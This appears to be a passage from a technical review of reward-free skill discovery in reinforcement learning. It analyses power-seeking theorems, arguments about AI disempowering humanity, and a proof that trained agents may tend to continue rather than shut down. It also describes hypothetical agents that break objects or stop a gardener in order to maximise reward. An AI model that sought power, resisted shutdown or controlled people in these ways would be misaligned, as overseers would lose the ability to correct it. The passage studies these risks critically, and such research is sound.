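The best-known formal results on power concern agents that maximize an ordinary reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

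POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where R is a reward function, V\*(s) is the highest expected return from s under that reward, and the average is over possible rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. In the four-door world, suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1. The power of the hall and of rooms A, B and C is then 0.81, and the power of room D is 0.5.

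Turner and colleagues prove that, for most rewards, a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. One state has more options than another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, after some states swap labels. "Most" means that, for any reward, of all the ways to reassign its values among the states, at least as many give the state with more options more power than the other as give it less.

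They also prove that agents maximizing average reward tend not to end up in any particular state that they could stay in forever, as long as there are other such states. In the example with random rewards, locking itself in room D is the agent's best option only 22.5% of the time.

An action that leads to a state with more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one example, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, but going north-east is optimal for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions.

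These theorems could apply to a skill learner once its discriminator stops changing, because each skill then has a fixed reward that depends only on the state. Suppose each of four skills has its own room. Skill 1 gets 2 bits per step in room A and a large penalty in the other rooms, and the other skills get the same values for their own rooms. To maximise three of these rewards, the agent should stay out of room D, which agrees with the theorem. To maximise the fourth, it should enter room D. Training uses all four rewards, so the agent can still learn to lock itself in, even though keeping options open is better under most of them.

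Thorstad's objection to this way of counting is that an agent acts on the reward it has, not on reassigned versions of it. Skill discovery is unusual because the reassigned versions are the rewards of the agent's other skills.

The theorems don't apply to training as a whole, because they assume a fixed reward. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends on the agent's policy or on the transition probabilities, so it can change as the agent learns. Skill rewards fit this definition. If skill 1 moves from room A to room B, the discriminator changes, which may change the reward of every other skill. Turner and colleagues mention intrinsic motivation only as an example of a reward whose exact form people might not know in advance.

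*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. Its results instead require the decision procedure to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing a parameter, such as the reward, can redirect its choices to other outcomes. This could cover an agent that continues training on a task. During reward-free practice, however, there is no task reward to change, and relabelling the states does not change the mutual information. Applying the results to this phase would require showing that another parameter, perhaps the choice of outcome variable, can redirect a skill learner in the required way.

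The two kinds of objective also differ in whether they encourage everyday damage. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase in a room straight away, because this would remove options. Suppose a skill learner can finish in any of ten positions, with the vase whole or broken. Its skills can carry 4.32 bits if it breaks the vase in half of its episodes, but at most 3.32 bits if it never does. When resets restore the vase for each episode, the skill-learning objective favours learning to break it.

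### Does wanting options mean wanting power?

Philosophers have questioned whether an agent that favours having more options will therefore seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent has randomly chosen desires and asks which decisions would be rational for it. Gallow finds a tendency to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and allow more choices later, but no general tendency towards survival, better thinking or acquiring resources. For example, an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire resources first.

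Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but few try to become one, because of the time it takes and the risk of failure. This objection has less force against an agent whose reward is empowerment, because the agent is rewarded for having options whether or not they are useful for something else. It still has to weigh the time it takes to get them, since each step on the way to a better place brings less reward.

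An agent could like having options without pursuing anywhere near enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about dangerous AI often treat as one: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would pursue enough to disempower humanity. Disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with, a point Thorstad takes from Gallow. With an empowerment reward, whether the agent would lose options this way depends on the outcome variable. People who respond in varied ways to the agent's actions could add to its empowerment, while people who block its actions would reduce it.

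Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that options often can't be ranked by power unless we know what the agent wants. The idea is more predictive when an agent has a real chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Empowerment gives every state a number by which to rank it, but that number depends on the horizon and the outcome variable. For example, if the agent's sensors don't register the dial in room D, its empowerment there falls from 4 bits to zero.

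Empowerment can also differ from power as Turner and colleagues define it. They describe two states that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path. From that state, the agent can choose independently which state to visit early and which to visit later, whereas from the other, the early choice determines the later state. Empowerment based on the final state doesn't capture this difference, but empowerment based on whole trajectories could.

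### Agents that look for food without a reward

The clearest example of an agent that preserves its options comes from outside skill learning. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose that agents maximize how much of the space of future actions and states they occupy. At each step, a maximum-occupancy agent receives

α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s,a),

where the first term rewards varied actions and the second rewards unpredictable next states. It maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards. An absorbing state, where the agent can only stay, gives zero reward forever, so the agent avoids it. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* discusses this objective too, and *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes the resulting behaviour as life-preserving.

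In the four-door world, each action leads to a different state, so with α = 1 and β = 0 the maximum-occupancy agent is the same as the skill learner that counts all its later information. With γ = 0.9, it enters the locked room about once in 5,000 visits to the hall. It doesn't avoid door D completely, because using it very rarely adds a little variety and the expected loss is small.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested what happens when the agent needs a resource to keep moving. They placed it in a grid with four rooms, each with food in one corner. Every step used one unit of energy, and the agent died when it had none left. The agent built up a reserve and visited all four rooms, going almost directly to the food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating mostly stayed near one food source, and an agent that moved at random died before it had seen much of the grid.

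This is good evidence that an agent can seek resources without any reward for them. It doesn't show that the agent would accumulate far more than it needs. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also built the need for food into the environment and, in this test, calculated the best policy from known dynamics, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary training would produce the same behaviour.

An agent's preference for having more options depends on the exact formula. Some algorithms penalize an agent for departing from a default policy instead of rewarding entropy directly. If the default picks evenly among the available actions, following it incurs no penalty, whether the agent has ten actions or one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that the preference for places with more actions then disappears. In the four-door world, such an agent would take door D a quarter of the time. DIAYN's bonus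 for random actions rewards entropy directly, but its robots have the same actions in every position, so the bonus doesn't favour any position for offering more actions.

A positive β causes a different problem, because it rewards the agent for chance events it can't control. When one room moved agents at random, those with a positive β could be drawn to it or repelled by it, depending on γ. Occupying many states is therefore a poor measure of power in a noisy world, even when it leads to survival.

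### Universal agents

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideally intelligent agent would seek power for its own sake as well as for the rewards it brings. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans to maximize its expected reward. A related agent, Self-AIXI, avoids the exhaustive planning by learning to predict its own actions. Their central formula is, in simplified notation,

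variational empowerment = I(actions; future) − Σ D(π\*‖ζ),

where π\* is the optimal policy and ζ is the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. As Self-AIXI learns, its predictions approach the optimal policy and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximizes variational empowerment and therefore tends to seek states with many options.

But the divergence is only the gap between the bound and the information. Closing it is like improving a discriminator without changing the skills. Suppose the only reward in the four-door world is in room D. The optimal agent goes straight there, and after enough experience it predicts its own actions perfectly. The gap is then zero, but the agent's actions carry no information about the future, and learning to maximize reward has led it to a room where its empowerment is also zero.

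Hayashi and Takahashi also describe an agent choosing between a region with many possible actions and one with few, when both give the same short-term reward. An agent with an empowerment bonus would prefer the first region, as they say, but this follows from adding the bonus, and their derivation doesn't show that every universal agent has one. The paper contains no experiments, and its results assume unlimited computation.

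### What the agent keeps after training

A tendency that an agent learns in training matters only if it persists after training, and it can persist even when it no longer serves its purpose. In the game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level kept running to the end when researchers moved the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that its designers didn't intend.

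Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, analyse what this could mean for shutdown. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, in the form of a reward function for which its behaviour in training was optimal. Many goals fit, because training leaves open how the agent values states it never visited. The agent then reaches a new situation, from which it can't return to any familiar state, and can either shut down or carry on. The proof compares pairs of goals:

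1. Take a goal that fits the training behaviour and makes shutting down the best choice.
2. Pick a new state that the agent could keep returning to, and swap its reward with that of the shutdown state.
3. The new goal fits the training behaviour equally well, because the swap affects only unfamiliar states.
4. Under the new goal, the agent can collect the higher reward again and again by carrying on, so shutting down is no longer best.

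If there are n such states, at least n goals favour carrying on for every goal that favours shutting down. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals that favour one choice over the other favour carrying on.

The proof requires non-negative rewards and a discount factor close enough to 1. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random from those that fit, which lets them turn the count of goals into a prediction. These assumptions don't suit skill learning well. A policy that receives a skill code need not represent a goal, and it may behave arbitrarily in places it never visited under that code. Skill rewards are also negative wherever the discriminator does worse than chance. More importantly, the count is the same however the agent was trained, so it is no evidence that reward-free practice makes resistance to shutdown more likely than ordinary training does.

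Thorstad doubts that misgeneralization will become catastrophic because the known examples come mostly from very simple agents. Language models, by contrast, can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the treasure chests. This argument gives little reassurance about robots trained with DIAYN, which are also simple agents, although a simulated hopper has little power to misuse.

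After later training on a task, DIAYN's robots earned about the same reward as robots trained from scratch, which suggests that the task reward usually ends up determining their behaviour. But robots with similar rewards can behave differently, so a harmless-looking habit could persist. If designers freeze the skills and train a meta-controller to choose among them, the meta-controller learns from the task reward which skills to run, but the habits within each skill remain.

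### Being able to control and wanting to

Gregor and colleagues describe an agent's options as everything the agent could achieve, whatever its intentions. They treat seeking the state with the most options as a further aim that an agent may or may not have. In the four-door world, a fully trained skill learner can enter any room, but nothing in its training makes it prefer to have that ability. If a person chooses the code, the agent goes to the room that matches it.

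Skill discovery therefore leads to power more directly by making agents more capable. An agent that has practised pushing objects, opening doors and reaching distant places can do more in pursuit of whatever goal its skills are later used for, including a harmful one. Many recent experiments, including those by Levy and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, measure this ability. An agent can score highly on them without ever going out of its way to gain more control.

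A test of motivation would have to make the agent give something up to get more options. For example, room A could contain a key to a fifth room, and picking it up could take an extra step. An agent that seeks empowerment and looks far enough ahead would take that step, because the key raises one-step empowerment in the hall from 2 bits to 2.32 on every later visit. A skill learner with resets would pick up the key in many episodes and leave it behind in many others, because holding the key and not holding it are distinguishable outcomes.

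## Choosing and limiting what skills control

An agent that can satisfy the objective with static poses has no incentive to walk. The designer can create one by restricting the outcome variable, for example by giving the discriminator only the agent's position. The discriminator then can't distinguish skills that hold different poses in the same spot, so the agent has to go to different places to earn any reward.

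Sharma and colleagues call this restriction the x-y prior. They needed it to get competitive navigation skills from DIAYN, and with DADS it made the ant's path vary less between runs of the same skill. *Unsupervised Discovery of Continuous Skills on a Sphere* (2023) uses it for every discriminator it tests, because the ant's skills otherwise tend not to differ in position. When Park and colleagues built a version of DIAYN with this prior for their 2022 comparison, they also hid the position from the policy.

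The x-y prior contains a lot of human knowledge. More than a hundred numbers describe the ant, and someone has picked the two that matter for getting around. This choice helps if the later task is navigation, but not if the ant has to lift one leg over a wire.

Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of input directly in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*. They trained 100 skills on a simulated four-legged robot and divided the range of each measured quantity into 50 intervals. The table shows the average share of these intervals that the skills reached.

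| What the discriminator receives | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Linear and angular velocity | 42.9% |
| The same, plus the body's tilt | 49.6% |
| The same, plus joint positions and velocities | 22.2% |
| Three discriminators: one for velocity, one for tilt, one for joints | 58.7% |

Adding the joints to a single discriminator's input cut coverage by more than half. The reward rose fastest in this version, but most skills only held different poses. With three discriminators, the reward is the average of their scores. A skill that can be recognized only from its joints gets a reward of 4.6 nats from a single discriminator with all the inputs, but only 1.5 nats from the three together. Coverage is measured without the joints, so varied poses don't raise it, but the robot's stillness shows that the drop was real.

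### Changing one thing at a time

A restricted outcome variable removes the reward for irrelevant changes, but it doesn't discourage them. An ant trained on position alone can knock over whatever is in its way at no cost. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, add a cost. They describe the state as a list of variables and give each skill one or more of them as targets. A change in any other variable between the start and the end of the skill is a side effect. The reward is

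r = Σ r_i − ℓ(s₀, s_T),

where the sum runs over the target variables, r_i is the usual skill reward computed from variable i alone, and ℓ penalizes changes in all the other variables. The usual reward can come from VIC, DIAYN or the distance-based method LSD. In the VIC and DIAYN versions, changing a non-target variable costs up to 10. With 16 equally likely skills, being perfectly recognizable earns only 2.77 nats, so a single broken object can easily outweigh it.

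Colaço Carr and colleagues tested the method in three small grids:

- **FourRooms** has four tools to pick up.
- **ForageWorld** has two kinds of resource, and three plants that die if the agent walks over them.
- **MudWorld** has a treasure that the agent can't collect without getting muddy. It then leaves tracks until it washes in a puddle.

Focused skills fetched an object and then returned to the start, because the agent's own position also counts as a non-target variable. In FourRooms, an agent with one skill per tool can collect all four tools by running the skills in a row. Colaço Carr and colleagues measured the share of states that chains of skills could reach, summed over chain lengths. Focusing the skills raised this total from 0.35 to 1.86 for VIC, from 0.62 to 1.69 for DIAYN and from 0.61 to 1.84 for LSD.

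One test used rewards that did not account for damage. In ForageWorld, the agent earned the reward for collecting the resources and reaching a corner, however many plants it destroyed. In MudWorld, the reward did not depend on the tracks the agent left. Agents with ordinary skills earned the reward but caused damage, while agents with focused skills avoided it. In MudWorld, focused skills trained without the penalty couldn't complete the task even with the full reward.

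This protection covers only what is on the list. If the designers had not made the plants a state variable, the agent would not have been penalized for destroying them. The penalty also compares the final state with the starting state, rather than with what would have happened without the agent. If a gardener digs up a plant while the skill is running, the agent receives the penalty, so it could get a higher reward by stopping the gardener. A penalty meant to limit an agent's influence can therefore encourage it to control other people.

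### When one change brings another

Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, limit side effects with mutual information instead. Their method, DUSDi, gives the skill code one component for each state variable. A driving agent could then have separate components for speed, steering and headlights, and set all three at once. The objective is

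Σ [I(Sⁱ;Zⁱ) − λ I(S^¬i;Zⁱ)],

where Sⁱ is variable i, Zⁱ is its component of the code, and S^¬i is all the other variables together. The first term rewards each component for controlling its own variable, and the second penalizes it for revealing itself in the rest.

The weight λ has to be below 1 because some variables can't change without others changing too. If a robot can move a box only by pushing it with a stick, the stick's position may reveal as much about the intended box position as the box's own position does. If each provides 2 bits of information, the reward for learning to move the box would be zero with λ = 1, but 1.8 bits with λ = 0.1, the value used in all the experiments.

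DUSDi estimates both terms of its objective with the Barber–Agakov lower bound. The penalty should use an upper bound instead, because with a lower bound a poor discriminator can make a large side effect look small. Hu and colleagues accept this because upper bounds are harder to compute.

On a scale from 0 to 1, DUSDi's skill components scored between 0.71 and 0.86 for affecting separate variables in three environments, while a version of DIAYN with the same kind of skill code scored below 0.02. A meta-controller was then trained on 13 tasks with the skills frozen. DUSDi did better than DIAYN, and better than METRA on most tasks. Its advantage was clearest where the agent had to control several things at once, such as ten moving points that each had their own station. On a two-legged walker, whose tasks only involved moving its body around, DUSDi did about as well as earlier methods.

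Colaço Carr and colleagues object that low mutual information doesn't mean few side effects. If a robot arm knocks over a cup of coffee whichever position it moves to, the cup's state carries no information about the skill, so DUSDi's penalty is zero.

Entangled variables make this worse. Suppose the arm has four equally likely target positions, and it can't reach one of them without knocking over the cup. The state of the cup then carries 0.81 bits about the target. If the arm knocks the cup over for the other three targets too, the cup always ends up in the same state and carries no information. DUSDi's objective therefore favours knocking it over every time, whereas with a direct penalty on changes, the arm would do so only when necessary.

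The grid experiments support this. DUSDi explored FourRooms about as well as focused skills did, but its skills damaged plants in ForageWorld and didn't wash off the mud in MudWorld, where only agents with focused skills completed the task. These grids are tiny, however, and nobody has yet shown that the direct penalty works on robots. Both methods also need a list of variables. Hu and colleagues got similar results from camera images in one environment, but first had to train a network to separate the objects.

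### Motions, labels and games

Listing variables is a poor way to describe a style of walking, so some methods use examples or judgements instead.

**Recorded motions.** *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* starts from 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. It trains an encoder to give all the states in one recording the same direction on a sphere, and different recordings different directions. It then trains a humanoid with DIAYN's reward. For the code z_m of recording m, the reward is

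constant + κ μ(s)·z_m,

where μ(s) is the direction of the current state and κ is a fixed number. The reward is highest when the humanoid's state matches the recording, so DIAYN's reward has turned into a reward for imitation. Other codes produce variations on the recorded movements. The humanoid has 69 action dimensions, and METRA made its limbs move independently and at random. With the recordings, it reproduced all five kinds of movement with average errors of 6.7 to 7.7 cm. It also kept to a requested style better than imitation-learning methods did.

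In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, a person labels short clips with a category of behaviour, such as running, or as irrelevant. A classifier is trained on these labels. Each skill is assigned a category and earns an extra reward when the classifier recognizes that category in its behaviour. The usual alternative is to ask the person which of two clips is better. In a two-dimensional world with up to 16 categories, skills trained on such comparisons covered the categories much less well once there were four or more.

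On simulated robots, the method outperformed unguided methods, including ComSD. With 40 labels instead of 1,400, it still beat ComSD before any training on the task. But the relevant kinds of behaviour were the test tasks themselves, and a program generated the labels from the task rewards. The experiments therefore mainly show that knowing the tasks in advance helps. In a small test with human labels, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes and got similar skills.

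**Good and bad states.** *COLLIE* uses states labelled good, neutral or bad, and extends these labels to unlabelled states. It learns METRA's representation φ, which places states a few steps apart close together. It multiplies METRA's reward by a weight between 0 and 2 that rises near good examples and falls near bad ones. For example, a state whose distance in φ is 0.2 from the nearest bad example, 2 from the nearest neutral one and 3 from the nearest good one gets a weight of 0.23.

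Each score in the table is the number of safe squares the robot visited minus the number of unsafe squares it visited. "Ideal weights" means the designers set the weight of every state by hand.

| Task | METRA | COLLIE | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, stay in the north | −1,426 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant, stay within a range | −1,247 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid a hole | 1,179 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
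| Humanoid, avoid a hole | 22 | 81 | 75 |

COLLIE needed only 40 labelled clips for the ant and 100 for the humanoid, which learned from images. COLLIE made little difference when the ant had to avoid a hole, a task where METRA already scored well. The weight is never negative, so the agent can still earn some reward by crossing a bad area, though less than it would elsewhere.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* adds a reward for winning games to skill discovery. The agent plays against earlier versions of itself in games where two ants wrestle or fence, two robot arms play air hockey, or two humanoids box. One policy picks among five or six skills every ten steps and learns only from the game reward. A second policy carries out the chosen skill and earns the game reward plus a small reward for making the skills distinguishable. The discriminator receives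 only the agent's own body state, so it can't identify a skill from what the opponent does.

The paper measured whether the skills differed in meaning by comparing an AI model's descriptions of videos of them. Skills with no apparent use counted as identical. The game-trained skills were about twice as diverse as those from the best of DIAYN, DADS and METRA on the ant and the humanoid, and 28% more diverse on the arm. Five people, two of them authors, also combined the skills to steer the robots through mazes and push a cube, succeeding at least 84% of the time on each task. However, the game limits what the agent learns, and the paper notes that boxing is unlikely to teach a robot to handle objects with its fingers.

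### Behaviour that nobody has seen

People can label only what the agent has already done. Suppose COLLIE's designers have labelled the hall of the four-door world as good, but the agent has never entered room D. The room is one step from the hall, so the distance between them in φ is at most 1. If the nearest neutral and bad examples are both 3 away from room D, the room gets a weight of 1.68 out of 2, even though the agent could never leave after entering it.

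The error comes from COLLIE's assumption that neighbouring states are usually about equally desirable. This assumption fails at a cliff edge or a door that locks. COLLIE reduces the problem by asking for labels on the states least like those already labelled. Its nearest-example rule is guaranteed to have an error rate at most about twice the lowest possible, but only as the number of labels grows without limit. With 10 labelled clips instead of 40, the ant's score for staying in the north fell from 1,333 to 801, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 129 to 654.

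Useful behaviour can be missing too. When *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* chose clips at random, only 2% of the hopper's labels went to a relevant kind of behaviour. Choosing clips with the classifier raised this to over half, but a classifier can't select a backflip that the robot has never done. Waiting for an example is worse with hazards, because the robot has to enter a dangerous area before anyone can label what it did there. This is harmless in simulation but could destroy a real robot.

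### Different answers from a language model

*UpSkill* changes the outcome variable from states to text. A language model receives a strategy number from 1 to 5 before each problem and earns a reward for answers that depend on the number. The purpose is to raise the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. No discriminator is necessary, because the model itself gives the probability of every word. For each token (a word or part of one), the reward is

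log p(token | problem, strategy, text so far) − log [average of this probability over all strategies].

*UpSkill* uses the sum of these rewards to estimate how much information the answer carries about the strategy. The estimate is too high, because the average gives every strategy equal weight even after the text has revealed which one is running. Suppose one strategy always writes "aaaa" and the other always writes "bbbb", regardless of the preceding text. The answer carries 1 bit, but the reward is 1 bit for each of the four tokens, or 4 bits in total. The reward therefore encourages strategies to keep differing throughout the answer.

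In the first test, a small model received three digits and had to make one of them by combining the other two. When trained only for correctness, it settled on one approach and succeeded 79.3% of the time, whether it had one attempt or five. With the added reward, a single attempt succeeded only 39.0% of the time, but at least one of five succeeded 89.7% of the time.

The second test used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The table shows the percentage-point change in the success rate over five attempts, compared with the original model.

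| Model | Correctness reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | +3.8 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | +5.2 | −9.8 |

Unlike in the digit test, the two larger models didn't lose accuracy on single attempts. When trained with the diversity reward alone, without correct answers to learn from, Qwen gained 5.2 points and Llama 0.8. The gains did not carry over to programming problems. The main GSM8K comparison leaves out failed training runs, so the method is probably less reliable than it appears in the table.

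*UpSkill* proves that more mutual information implies a larger gain over several attempts, but it assumes that strategies with different texts also have different success rates. Five strategies that differ only in their opening sentence break this assumption. Like a robot's static poses, they can produce 2.32 bits of mutual information without solving any more problems. Even when the strategies solve more problems, the model has only increased its control over its own text, so a higher score is not evidence of greater influence over the world.

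### Is a guided method still unsupervised?

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* argues that mutual information mainly sorts behaviour that something else produces. If so, whatever guides that behaviour largely decides what the agent learns. In the humanoid experiment the guidance comes from the recordings, and in the games it comes from the reward for winning. This account fits robots with many joints, which can move in countless distinct but useless ways. It fits less well in small environments, where Levy and colleagues got thousands of distinct skills from the information objective without any guidance.

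If "unsupervised" means training without a task reward, then the x-y prior, DUSDi and focused skills qualify, even though people choose or list the variables. The game-trained agents do not, because winning a boxing match is a task. Methods that learn from labels are in between, because nobody writes a reward function but the labels become part of one.

When a guided method beats DIAYN or METRA, the reason may be a better algorithm or the extra knowledge it was given. Sharma and colleagues separated these two effects by giving DIAYN the same x-y prior as DADS. COLLIE's comparison with DoDont, an earlier guided method, similarly used the same kind of online labels for both. With those labels, COLLIE's lead shrank to 1,333 against 1,307 when the ant had to stay in the north, but COLLIE scored 362 against −428 when the ant had to stay within a range.
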